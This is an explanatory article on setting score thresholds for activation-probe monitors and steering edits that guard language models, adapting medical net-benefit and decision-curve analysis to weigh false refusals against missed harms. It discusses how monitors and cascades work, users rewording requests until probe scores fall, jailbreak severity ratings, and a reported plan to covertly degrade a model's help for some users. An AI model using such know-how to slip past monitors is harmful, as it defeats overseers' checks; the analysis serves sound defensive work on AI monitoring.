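# Choosing thresholds for activation-based AI safety monitors and edits when errors have unequal costs

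## Activation monitors, activation edits and their thresholds

An activation monitor is a safeguard that reads numbers a large language model computes internally while it handles a conversation. It raises an alarm when those numbers resemble the ones associated with harmful use, such as planning a cyberattack. An activation edit changes the numbers while the model runs to change its behavior, for example by making it refuse to answer. Google DeepMind and OpenAI run activation monitors on their own models, and Anthropic has tested one on production traffic.

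A monitor produces a score, and the safeguard acts when that score exceeds a chosen threshold. If the threshold is too low, the safeguard interrupts people who are doing nothing wrong, and if it is too high, harmful requests get through. These two mistakes are rarely equally harmful, so the right threshold depends on how much worse one is than the other.

### From activations to one score

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a vector of a few thousand numbers for that token. These vectors are called activations. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models used in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024), has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector, so it produces about 131,000 numbers for each token.

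The simplest way to get something useful out of them is a linear probe. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, treat it as the baseline method: take a set of labelled examples and fit a logistic regression to the activations of one layer. If h_t is the activation vector at token t, the probe computes

s_t = w · h_t + b, and then p_t = 1 / (1 + e^(−s_t)).

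Training finds the weights w and the constant b that best separate harmful examples from harmless ones. The resulting score p_t lies between 0 and 1, like a probability, but this training does not guarantee that 90% of the tokens scoring 0.9 belong to harmful requests.

The monitor gives one score per token, but the decision usually concerns a whole request or conversation. The obvious ways to combine the scores are their mean and their maximum. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, also uses a moving average. The average starts at zero, and at each token it becomes half the new score plus half the previous average. The conversation's score is the highest value the average reaches.

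Suppose a conversation has 1,000 tokens, and all of them score 0.05 except the ones named below.

| Exception | Mean | Maximum | Highest moving average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stray token at 0.9 | 0.051 | 0.90 | 0.475 |
| Ten tokens in a row at 0.9 | 0.059 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With a threshold of 0.6, the mean misses the ten-token passage because 990 low-scoring tokens pull the average down. The maximum catches the passage but also fires on the stray token. The moving average catches the passage and ignores the stray token, though the numbers in this example were chosen to produce that result.

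In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks and tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens. A linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks in these long prompts. Using a moving average instead cut the misses to 1.7% but raised the share of harmless long prompts flagged from 0.5% to 13.6%, presumably because a million tokens offer many chances for a short run of high scores. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) looked for conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, a property that often depends on the whole text. The mean did nearly as well as the best alternatives on this task. Several newer probes learn from data how much weight to give each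 token.

Probes are attractive mainly because they need little extra computation. The model has to compute its activations anyway to answer, so a probe adds little more than one multiplication and one addition for each number it reads. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter model used as a checker would take about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

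Besides adding arithmetic, a probe can slow the model's output. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect for a more elaborate probe that carries a memory from token to token, with each generated token held back until its score arrived. With 64 simultaneous users, output fell by 4.8% when the probe shared a processor with the model and by 0.6% when it had its own extra processor. Both figures are small beside the roughly 25% overhead that Anthropic's researchers reported for using one of the company's smaller models to filter inputs to a larger one.

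### Changing the activations

To build an activation edit, also called steering, a researcher runs the model on examples that show some behaviour, such as refusal, and on examples that do not, then computes a vector v that points from the second set of activations towards the first. While the model answers, the software replaces the activation h at chosen layers with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the edit. In *What Drives Representation Steering* (2026), the edit applies at every token, with a positive α pushing the model towards refusing and a negative α towards complying.

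An edit that is always on pushes every answer the same way, so adding a refusal vector makes the model refuse harmless requests along with harmful ones. Lee and colleagues therefore made the edit conditional. Their software measures how closely the activations align with a second vector, built from harmful and harmless prompts, and adds the refusal vector only if that alignment falls on the chosen side of a threshold. In a test on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, the conditional edit raised the refusal rate of Hermes 2 Pro, an open model, from 19.3% to 83.3% on harmful prompts and from 1.0% to 2.4% on harmless ones. A conditional edit contains a monitor, so whoever sets it up has to choose a threshold as well as a strength.

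### What happens after an alarm

A system can respond to a high score by editing the activations, blocking the request or letting a weaker model answer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that when a classifier flags a risky cybersecurity request, the older Opus 4.8 may answer instead of the newer model, with a notice to the user. The system simply blocks attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning.

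A developer can also send the flagged request to a second check that uses more compute, an arrangement called a cascade. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested an Anthropic cascade on a month of production traffic. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the two together marked 0.05% for refusal. A cascade can also end in human review. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes activation classifiers that score every token its models generate in certain internal training and testing runs. Automated investigators examine what the classifiers flag, and a likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers a page to staff, who must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the whole system uses roughly 20% as much compute as the activity it monitors,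 so a monitoring system can need substantial compute even when its first-stage probe needs almost none.

The mildest response is to log the score and take no other action for now, and the strongest is to stop the request before the next token appears. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents software that supports both. When the probe only logs scores, it runs alongside the model and doesn't delay the answer.

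Edits have proved more contentious than monitors, at least when users cannot see them. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned to make the model less effective at frontier AI development through steering vectors and other hidden changes. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to a passage thezvi quoted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The plan caused an outcry. Willison, in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduced the company's apology and its new policy of visibly switching to Opus 4.8. A June 11 changelog entry in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) notes the change.

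The threshold should depend on the response to an alarm, because that response determines how much harm a false alarm does. A log entry does not directly harm the user, a weaker answer does some harm, and a block may lose the user an afternoon's work.

### Two kinds of error

Whatever the response, each request ends in one of four ways.

| | Safeguard acts | Safeguard does not act |
|---|---|---|
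| Harmful request | True positive | False negative (missed harm) |
| Harmless request | False positive (false refusal) | True negative |

"False refusal" here includes cases where a harmless request gets a worse answer because the safeguard acted. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful requests on which the safeguard acts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless requests on which it acts. The false negative rate is one minus the TPR. Each rate is calculated from only one row of the table, so none of them depends on how common harmful requests are.

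The false alarm rate depends on whether one case is a single step or a whole task. An AI agent may take many steps on a task, and each step is another chance for a false alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the example of a harmless task with ten steps and an FPR of 5% at each. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

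Lowering a monitor's threshold can only add alarms, and it adds them for both harmful and harmless inputs, so changing the threshold can't catch more harm while also flagging fewer harmless inputs. Alfano and colleagues tried two thresholds for the same probe on 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless cybersecurity requests. The higher threshold caught 67.6% of the harmful requests and flagged 2.0% of the harmless ones. The lower threshold caught 78.7% and flagged 5.7%.

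A better probe can reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. On short prompts, the mean-based linear probe that Kramár and colleagues tested flagged 1.05% of ordinary requests and missed 13.7% of attacks. A probe design they found through automated search flagged 0.1% and missed 9.7%. New classifiers do not always reduce both kinds of error. Anthropic acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* that its new cybersecurity classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

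A ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots TPR against FPR across all possible thresholds. A better probe has a higher curve. Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, the AUROC, which equals the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

The AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so it can hide poor performance at the low FPRs where a public service has to operate. FPRs below 1% take up only one hundredth of the plot's width, so a probe could catch nothing in that region, catch everything beyond it, and still have an AUROC of 0.99. The best probe that McKenzie and colleagues built averaged an AUROC above 0.95 on their development data but detected only 43% of high-stakes conversations at an FPR of 1%. Gao reports a monitor with an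 AUROC of 0.92 that detected none of 38 cases in which an agent followed malicious instructions, at a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5%. Gao had required at least 40 such cases and so counts this result as insufficiently supported, but it is still a reason not to choose a monitor by its AUROC alone.

### A million requests a day

Suppose a service receives one million requests a day and 100 of them are harmful. The prevalence of harm, π, is then 0.0001. The figure is invented, but Cunningham, Peng and colleagues likewise assumed in their cost estimates that harmful inputs make up a negligible fraction of real traffic. Suppose also that the safeguard blocks every request it flags.

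At an FPR of 0.1%, a safeguard that receives 999,900 harmless requests a day stops about 1,000 of them. Even if it also catches all 100 harmful requests, about 91% of its alarms are false. For half the alarms to be correct, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.01%, with every harmful request still caught. The conditional edit on Hermes 2 Pro raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts by 1.4 percentage points, or seven prompts in a test set of 500. At that rate, this service would refuse about 14,000 additional harmless requests a day, compared with the 1,000 stopped at an FPR of 0.1%.

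Now give the service a probe with three possible thresholds, again with invented but plausible error rates.

| FPR | TPR | Harmless requests stopped | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | about 10,000 | 95 | 5 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 80% | about 1,000 | 80 | 20 | 7.4% |
| 0.01% | 50% | about 100 | 50 | 50 | 33% |

The 0.01% setting has the most trustworthy alarms, but that alone doesn't justify choosing it, because it misses half the harmful requests. Raising the FPR from 0.1% to 1% catches 15 more harmful requests a day and stops about 9,000 more harmless ones, or 600 false refusals for each extra catch. That many false refusals may be justified to prevent working help with a biological weapon, but not to prevent a rude poem.

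Deciding whether to move to 1% requires a judgement about how many false refusals are as bad as one missed harm, which even precise error rates cannot provide. This number is the cost ratio, R. The move is worthwhile if R is 1,000 but not if it is 100. Choosing the right threshold for a given R is much like deciding how suspicious a test result must be before ordering a biopsy, a problem for which medical statisticians have a measure called net benefit.

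## How medicine turns costs into a decision threshold

A doctor who suspects cancer can rarely be sure without a biopsy, which hurts and can cause an infection. Waiting to be certain before ordering one gives tumours time to grow, but ordering one for every patient would injure many healthy people. In the 1970s, medical researchers worked out how to calculate how probable a disease must be before acting does more good than harm. The same calculation works for a safeguard that blocks requests.

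### The rule for one case

Let p be the probability that a particular request is harmful. If the safeguard lets the request through, the expected loss is p times the loss from a missed harm. If it blocks the request, the expected loss is (1 − p) times the loss from a false refusal. Blocking is better when

p × (loss from a missed harm) > (1 − p) × (loss from a false refusal).

Now divide both sides by the loss from a false refusal. The ratio of the two losses is the cost ratio R, so the condition becomes p × R > 1 − p, which rearranges to p > 1/(1 + R). The right-hand side is the threshold probability:

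p_t = 1 / (1 + R).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, p_t (where t now stands for "threshold", not for a token) is 50%. It falls to 10% when R is 9, to about 1% when R is 100 and to about 0.1% when R is 1,000. A large R therefore justifies blocking requests that are almost certainly innocent. At R = 1,000, for example, a safeguard should block a request with a 1-in-500 chance of being harmful, even though 499 out of 500 such refusals will be mistakes.

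The cost ratio can also be calculated from the threshold, using R = (1 − p_t)/p_t. In its 2015 guideline on suspected cancer, the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) used a 3% risk of cancer as the benchmark for referring adults urgently. That implies a cost ratio of 0.97/0.03, or about 32, so missing one cancer counts as much as urgently referring about 32 people without cancer.

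The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced the rule to clinical medicine in 1975. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out their derivation, which begins with a value for each of four outcomes: treated or untreated, with or without the disease. Let B be how much treatment helps a patient who has the disease, and H how much it harms one who doesn't. Then p_t = 1/(1 + B/H), so R is B/H.

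B measures only what the treatment changes, so a useless treatment has a B of zero even if the disease is severe. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that causes a serious side effect in 1% of people and cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth. If the two events are equally bad, the drug is worth taking only above a 10% risk of heart attack, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If it cut the risk by a fifth, it would be worth taking above 5%. Likewise, if a blocked user can get the same answer from another service in a minute, blocking prevents little harm, and R should be smaller than the seriousness of the request suggests.

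*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) later added the option of ordering a further test, which is worthwhile only when the probability of disease lies between two thresholds.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) is the standard reference for machine learning. It allows all four outcomes to have a cost, including the correct decisions, and shows that the best decision still depends on a single threshold. Two differences determine that threshold: how much worse a false alarm is than leaving a harmless case alone, and how much worse a miss is than a catch. Elkan recommends training on the data as they are, estimating probabilities, and applying the threshold afterwards, rather than building the costs into the classifier by changing the mix of training examples. This lets products with different cost ratios share the same probe.

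### From one case to a point on the ROC curve

The rule needs a probability for each request. A developer who knows only a monitor's error rates can reach the same decision through the ROC curve. With losses measured in false refusals, the average loss per request is

π × (1 − TPR) × R + (1 − π) × FPR.

Lowering the threshold a little raises the true positive rate by dTPR and the false positive rate by dFPR. The extra catches save π × R × dTPR, and the extra false refusals cost (1 − π) × dFPR. It pays to keep lowering the threshold until the two amounts are equal, which happens where the slope of the curve is

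dTPR/dFPR = (1 − π) / (π × R).

Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, derive the same condition with p_t/(1 − p_t) in place of 1/R.

A typical ROC curve starts steep, because the highest-scoring requests include many harmful ones, and flattens as the threshold falls. If the required slope is large, the developer has to stop early on the curve, where the monitor raises few alarms. The required slope is larger when harmful requests are rarer, because lowering the threshold then flags more harmless requests for every harmful one. It is also larger when misses are less serious, because each extra catch is worth less.

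The hypothetical service from the previous section receives a million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, and has three possible settings. The table adds the two extremes of blocking nothing and blocking everything, and gives the cost ratio at which switching from one setting to the next starts to reduce the total cost.

| Move | Extra harmful requests caught | Extra harmless requests stopped | Worthwhile if R exceeds |
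|---|---|---|---|
| Block nothing → FPR 0.01% | 50 | about 100 | 2 |
| FPR 0.01% → 0.1% | 30 | about 900 | 30 |
| FPR 0.1% → 1% | 15 | about 9,000 | 600 |
| FPR 1% → block everything | 5 | about 990,000 | 198,000 |

A developer with R = 100 should choose an FPR of 0.1%, and one with R = 1,000 should choose 1%. Neither needs to know R very exactly, since any R between 30 and 600 leads to the same setting.

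The threshold probability applies to the least suspicious request that the safeguard stops, not to the average one. At an FPR of 0.1%, 7.4% of all alarms are genuine, well above the 1% that R = 100 requires. But the requests added by raising the FPR to 1% would be much less suspicious than those already stopped. Only 15 in about 9,000 of them are harmful, or 0.17%, which is below the required 1%.

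### Net benefit

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, combined the gains and losses from using a test into one figure. For N cases it is

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × p_t/(1 − p_t),

where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives. Since p_t/(1 − p_t) equals 1/R, each false positive cancels 1/R of a true positive. Written with rates, the same quantity is π × TPR − (1 − π) × FPR / R.

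Net benefit is measured in true positives per case. A net benefit of 0.07 is equivalent to finding seven sick people in every hundred with no false positives. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) compares it to the profit of an importer who buys wine in euros and sells it in dollars, and who must convert the cost to dollars before subtracting it from the revenue. For a safety monitor, R is the exchange rate between false refusals and missed harms.

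Their worked example concerns 100 men with raised prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood that can indicate prostate cancer. Twenty-five of them have a high-grade tumour, the kind that needs treatment. Doctors could biopsy all 100, or they could first measure a new marker and biopsy only the 72 men with high levels of it, 22 of whom have a high-grade tumour. Using the marker spares 25 men an unnecessary biopsy but misses three high-grade tumours. Whether doctors should use it depends on R.

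| Threshold probability | R | Net benefit per 100 men, biopsy all | Net benefit per 100 men, use marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 21.1 | 19.4 |
| 10% | 9 | 16.7 | 16.4 |
| 20% | 4 | 6.3 | 9.5 |

The two policies are equally good when a missed cancer is as bad as about eight (25/3) unnecessary biopsies, which corresponds to a threshold of about 11%. The marker detects 88% of the cancers and correctly rules out cancer in 33% of the other men, but those two percentages alone are not enough to decide whether to use it.

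A test is worth using only if it has a higher net benefit than both default policies, "biopsy all" and "biopsy none." Acting on no one has a net benefit of zero. Acting on everyone has a net benefit of π − (1 − π)/R, which is close to the prevalence when p_t is near zero and falls to zero as p_t rises to the prevalence. In the invented service, it reaches zero at p_t = 0.01%, or R = 9,999. With any smaller R, blocking every request is worse than having no safeguard, so a safeguard should be compared with blocking nothing.

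A safeguard can be worse than no safeguard at all. At R = 100, the setting with an FPR of 1% catches 95 harmful requests a day, but its 9,999 false refusals cancel about 100 catches, for a net benefit of −5 per million requests. The net benefit is 70 at an FPR of 0.1% and 49 at 0.01%. At R = 1,000, the three settings have net benefits of 85, 79 and 50. The 1% setting is therefore the best of the three for a developer with R = 1,000, but worse than no safeguard for a developer with R = 100.

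### Drawing and reading a decision curve

A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of p_t values, with a line for each model and one for each default policy. To find a model's net benefit at each p_t, an analyst classifies as positive every case whose predicted probability is at least p_t, then computes net benefit from the numbers of true and false positives. The best policy at any p_t is the one with the highest line.

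The range of thresholds matters because people disagree about costs. In the 2016 paper, an imagined urologist chooses a range for prostate biopsy. He would do no more than ten biopsies to find one high-grade cancer, so his threshold is about 10%. He thinks nobody should have a biopsy at a risk below 5%, since about 5% of all 70-year-olds have such a cancer and biopsy has an infection rate of around 4%. He also can't imagine many patients refusing one at a risk above 20%, so his range is 5% to 20%. If one model has the highest line across that range, doctors can adopt it without settling their disagreement. If the lines cross inside the range, the choice of model depends on whose costs are used.

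The range of reasonable thresholds depends on how bad each kind of error is, and a decision curve then shows whether the model is useful within that range. Researchers sometimes use the curve to choose the threshold itself, which Vickers and colleagues call "a frequent and fundamental misunderstanding". For example, if a model beats the alternatives only at thresholds between 30% and 40%, it doesn't follow that patients should wait for a 30% risk before having treatment.

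The formula needs the prevalence in the population where the test will be used, which is rarely the same as in the test set. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *RETFound-enhanced community-based fundus disease screening*, evaluated an AI system for detecting eye disease on 1,890 retinal photographs, 41% of which showed disease. They took the error rates from those photographs but calculated net benefit with the much lower prevalence found in rural and urban China. The system had a higher net benefit in the cities, partly because eye disease is more common there. Probe evaluations need the same correction, because harmful requests often make up half of the test set.

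Net benefit also shows the assumptions behind some popular ways of choosing a threshold. One is to maximise TPR − FPR, known as the Youden index. The maximum lies where the ROC curve has a slope of 1, which is the right place only if R equals (1 − π)/π. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, using this method implies R = 9,999, whatever the developer believes about costs. Rousson and Zumbrunn applied it to a model predicting death from heart disease among 4,658 people and got a cutoff of about 31%. For patients whose own threshold was much higher or lower, using that cutoff soon became worse than treating everyone or treating no one.

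Judging a classifier by accuracy, the share of cases it classifies correctly, amounts to setting R to 1. In the invented service, a safeguard that never acts is 99.99% accurate. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine-learning conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure for this kind of classifier at two of them, ICML and FAccT, where more than half of the papers used it.

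### Two models for prostate biopsy

A model with a higher AUROC is not always more useful. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2011 study by Nam and others that compared two models for predicting whether a biopsy will find prostate cancer in a man with raised PSA. The Sunnybrook model had an AUROC of 0.67 and the PCPT model 0.61, so Sunnybrook was better at ranking men by risk. But it was somewhat miscalibrated, meaning that the risks it predicted did not match how often biopsies found cancer.

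A clinician can't tell from these facts whether the better ranking makes up for the wrong probabilities, or whether 0.61 is good enough to be worth using at all. The decision curve showed that below a threshold probability of about 30%, neither model had a higher net benefit than giving every man with raised PSA a biopsy. Very few men would require a 30% risk of cancer before agreeing to a biopsy, so for nearly everyone the best policy was to ignore both models.

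In their 2019 guide, Vickers and colleagues attribute the poor result to underestimated risk. If a man's true risk is 20% and the model gives 8%, a doctor using a 10% threshold will skip a biopsy that doctor and patient would both have wanted. AUROC can't detect this error because it depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every predicted risk by ten leaves the AUROC unchanged, but a man with a 40% risk would be told it was 4%.

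### Calibration, cost curves and the Brier score

So comparing a model's output directly with p_t requires calibrated probabilities. This is a serious limitation for probes, whose scores often aren't calibrated.

A developer can deal with this in two ways. The first is to convert the scores into probabilities, which needs labelled data and a realistic prevalence. The second is to leave the scores unchanged, calculate the net benefit of every possible cutoff on held-out data for the chosen R and the real prevalence, and keep the best one. This search only requires the scores to rank cases well. Elkan recommended it for naive Bayes classifiers, which tend to rank cases correctly while giving probabilities too close to 0 or 1. The two methods are related, because earlier theoretical work cited by Flores and colleagues found that picking the best cutoff amounts to recalibrating the model.

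The same search can distinguish bad calibration from bad ranking. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, suggest adding a line to the decision curve for the highest net benefit any cutoff could achieve at each p_t. The gap between that line and the model's own curve is the net benefit that recalibration alone could add. In their simulation, with 10,000 cases and a prevalence of 20%, the gain was substantial for thresholds between 10% and 60%. This plot for the Sunnybrook model would show whether it needed recalibration or better predictors.

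Millard and colleagues were mainly comparing decision curves with cost curves, which computer scientists developed for the same purpose. A cost curve plots expected loss instead of benefit. In the version they examine, the horizontal axis is the cost of a false positive divided by the combined cost of a false positive and a false negative, which is 1/(1 + R), or p_t. When the cutoff is also set to p_t, the result is a Brier curve, and at any single p_t the same model is always better on both the Brier curve and the decision curve. Someone who has settled on a cost ratio can use whichever plot is easier to read.

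The choice does matter when averaging over several thresholds. A decision curve gives a true positive the same value at every threshold and lets the cost of a false positive grow with p_t, while a Brier curve keeps the sum of the two costs fixed. Real costs may not follow either pattern. For example, older men are more likely to have complications from a biopsy and lose fewer years of life to a missed cancer, so both costs change with age. Similarly, catching a request about biological weapons is worth far more than catching an insult, so a net benefit of 70 is worth more for a monitor that detects such requests than for one that detects insults.

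The area under a Brier curve is the Brier score, a common measure of probability forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Flores and colleagues explain that the score is proportional to the expected loss averaged evenly over every value of p_t from 0 to 1. Assel and others had objected in 2017 that no clinician would consider most of those values. The objection is stronger for rare, severe harms. Every cost ratio above 99 corresponds to a p_t below 1%, and that range gets only a hundredth of the weight, so a probe could do badly there and still have an excellent Brier score. Flores and colleagues propose averaging only over the plausible range, such as 5% to 20% for a biopsy. A developer unsure whether R is nearer 100 or 1,000 could average from about 0.1% to 1%.

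### Can one ratio hold everything that matters?

A false refusal may waste ten minutes of a student's time or a night's work by a hospital's security team, and a missed harm may be a stolen password or a power cut. One number seems unlikely to cover all these cases.

Elkan showed that a choice between two actions, with two possible states of the world, depends on a single ratio, however many considerations go into that ratio. It can include time, money, pain and fairness, as long as someone is willing to weigh them against each other, which is the hard part. Looking back at the 1975 paper in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi note that people have a poor grasp of probabilities and find it hard to put values on outcomes. They also think the approach is easier to accept for populations than for individual patients. It may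 therefore be easier to accept for monitors, since a monitor's threshold is a policy for a population.

The ratio can also differ from case to case, and then a single threshold is wrong. Elkan's example is a bank deciding whether to refuse a card payment of x dollars. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, because it may prevent further fraud, while refusing a legitimate one costs $20 in annoyance. Approving a payment earns 2% of x if it is legitimate and loses all of x if it isn't. Refusing instead of approving therefore gains the bank 20 + x dollars if the payment is fraudulent and loses it 20 + 0.02x dollars if it is legitimate. The bank should refuse a $100 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds about 15%, but a $10,000 payment when it exceeds about 2%. Similarly, a safeguard could use one R for requests about malware and another for requests about lock-picking.

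The burden of running a test falls on every case, whatever the result, so it needs a separate term. If doctors would accept at most 30 scans to find one cancer, even with a perfect scan, Vickers and colleagues subtract 1/30 from the scan's net benefit. A monitor's extra computation could enter the formula in the same way, though for a probe the amount would be tiny.

Djulbegovic and colleagues warn of a subtler problem, counting the same consequence twice. This happens when doctors define a disease by the event that treatment is supposed to prevent, such as a new blood clot. The chance of that event then enters both the probability and the value of the outcome. Designers of AI safeguards can make a similar mistake. Suppose "harmful" means any request for help with a cyberattack, and only one in fifty such requests would lead to a real attack. Missing a harmful request then causes, on average,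 a fiftieth of the damage of an attack. But if "harmful" means only requests that would lead to an attack, p already includes the one in fifty, and also dividing the damage by 50 would set the threshold far too high.

When the consequences are too complex for any of these adjustments, a full decision analysis can list each consequence separately. Vickers and colleagues accept that net benefit simplifies such an analysis, and suggest doing the full analysis when the decision curve gives no clear winner. It is probably unnecessary for a model with lower net benefit than both default policies across the whole range of thresholds.

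### From patients to users

The algebra applies outside medicine to any decision with two actions, two states, finite losses, and losses that add up from case to case. A safeguard that either blocks or answers a request has two actions, but an edit with adjustable strength has many more.

Assuming that losses are finite is a real restriction, because some people regard certain harms as practically unlimited. In the invented service, blocking everything is the best policy when R is above 198,000. A developer who believes R is that high should close the service, or at least stop answering on that subject. Keeping it open means acting as if R were lower.

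Adding up losses is reasonable when each false refusal affects a different person. It is less reasonable when the same biologist is refused ten times in a week and gives up, since the tenth refusal may do more damage than the first. Addition also fails when the team reviewing alarms can read only 200 a day, because each false alarm may then keep them from reading a genuine one.

Other assumptions fit medicine better than they fit AI. Unlike tumours, people who want harmful answers can respond to the test by rewording their requests until the score falls, so the prevalence and the TPR may both change after the developer measures them. These users can also make 30 attempts in an afternoon, while a patient rarely repeats a test that often. A biopsy usually settles whether the man had cancer, but a developer who blocks a request may never find out what the user would have done with the answer.

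A man deciding whether to have a prostate biopsy bears the harm of either mistake, whether that is the pain of an unnecessary biopsy or an undetected cancer, so his doctor can ask how he weighs one against the other. With an AI monitor, a false refusal falls on the user, but a missed harm usually falls on a stranger, such as the owner of a hacked computer. Asking users for their preferred threshold would leave the stranger out, so someone else has to choose R on behalf of both.

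## Estimating the cost of false refusals and missed harms

Whoever chooses R on behalf of users and strangers can estimate how much damage each kind of mistake does and divide one estimate by the other, or ask people how many false refusals they would accept to prevent one missed harm. Either method gives a range for R, but that is often enough to pick a threshold.

### What a missed harm costs

The average cost of missing a harmful request is the product of three factors:

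The expected cost of a missed harm is the chance that the user goes on to attempt the harm, multiplied by how much the answer raises the chance of success, multiplied by the damage if the attempt succeeds.

Suppose one in fifty requests for help with breaking into company networks comes from someone who will really try, the answer raises that person's chance of success by ten percentage points, and a successful break-in does $200,000 of damage. A missed request then costs 0.02 × 0.1 × $200,000, or $400 on average. Using the full $200,000 to set R would make it 500 times too high.

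The chance of an attempt is hard to estimate because developers rarely learn what a user did with an answer. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which scientists used its Claude models for research that could have supported biological weapons. Anthropic can count only the cases it noticed, and nobody knows how many of them would have led to a weapon.

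Developers can measure the second factor, often called uplift, by experiment. Before releasing Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, Anthropic asked chemists with doctorates to plan a novel chemical agent. Seven worked with the model and three with only the internet, and outside experts graded the results. The model helped significantly, but the internet-only group was too small to measure by how much.

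Uplift also depends on what else is available. In a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, Anthropic compares the attacker's new abilities with what existing tools offer. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and a jailbreak that led a model to it before any other tool could find it would have been severe. Today the same output scores zero, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. So R should fall as other tools gain the same abilities, even if the model and the request stay the same.

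Severity estimates are usually uncertain by at least a factor of several. The jailbreak scale allows for this by using only five levels, each several times more serious than the one below.

### What a false refusal costs

A false refusal most directly harms the user, who may lose a minute rewording a question, or much more if the refusal interrupts a long task. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) mentions users whose sessions stopped partway through because of harmless requests.

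A developer can also lose users' trust and business when its model refuses a request. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured part of this effect using public logs covering 15 models. Because a model may refuse a prompt on one occasion and answer it on another, Kireyev could compare what users did after the same model refused or answered near-identical prompts. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and log with enough data for a precise estimate, a refusal lowered the share of users who sent another message by about 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

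These figures are only a rough guide to the cost of false refusals. The study covered only prompts that a moderation tool had scored as at least slightly risky, so some of the refusals were correct. The largest effect came from the original GPT-4 of March 2023. Users who end a conversation may also return later. Since the effect varied so much, a developer would do better to repeat the analysis on its own logs, which costs about $0.30 per 1,000 conversations.

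Other studies asked people for their opinions. Kireyev cites a 2025 analysis by Pasch of about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. Ethical refusals won 8% of their comparisons, compared with a usual 36%, though Pasch did not adjust for differences between the prompts. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that users were less satisfied with refusals than with hallucinations (false answers stated as fact), but that explaining the refusal helped considerably. The experiment's results may not apply to refusals on safety grounds.

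The last component is the harm done when a refusal withholds useful help. It is easy to overlook because the people harmed may never have used the model. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that nearly half of the proteins Mythos 5.1 designed for 12 biological targets bound to their targets in laboratory tests, compared with a typical 10–15% in the field. If a safeguard keeps such a tool from a drug developer, patients may wait longer for a treatment.

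### From estimates to a range

Suppose a false refusal wastes $4 of the user's time and drives away one user in ten, each worth $10 in future revenue. The lost revenue adds an average of $1, so a false refusal costs $5. If a missed harm costs $400, the cost ratio R is 400/5, or 80, and the threshold probability 1/(1 + R) is about 1.2%.

All four inputs are quite uncertain. If the three factors in the missed harm and the cost of a false refusal could each be three times too high or too low, and all four errors pushed R in the same direction, R could be anywhere from 1 to about 6,500. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel and combine to a factor of 3^√4, or 9, which gives a range of about 9 to 720.

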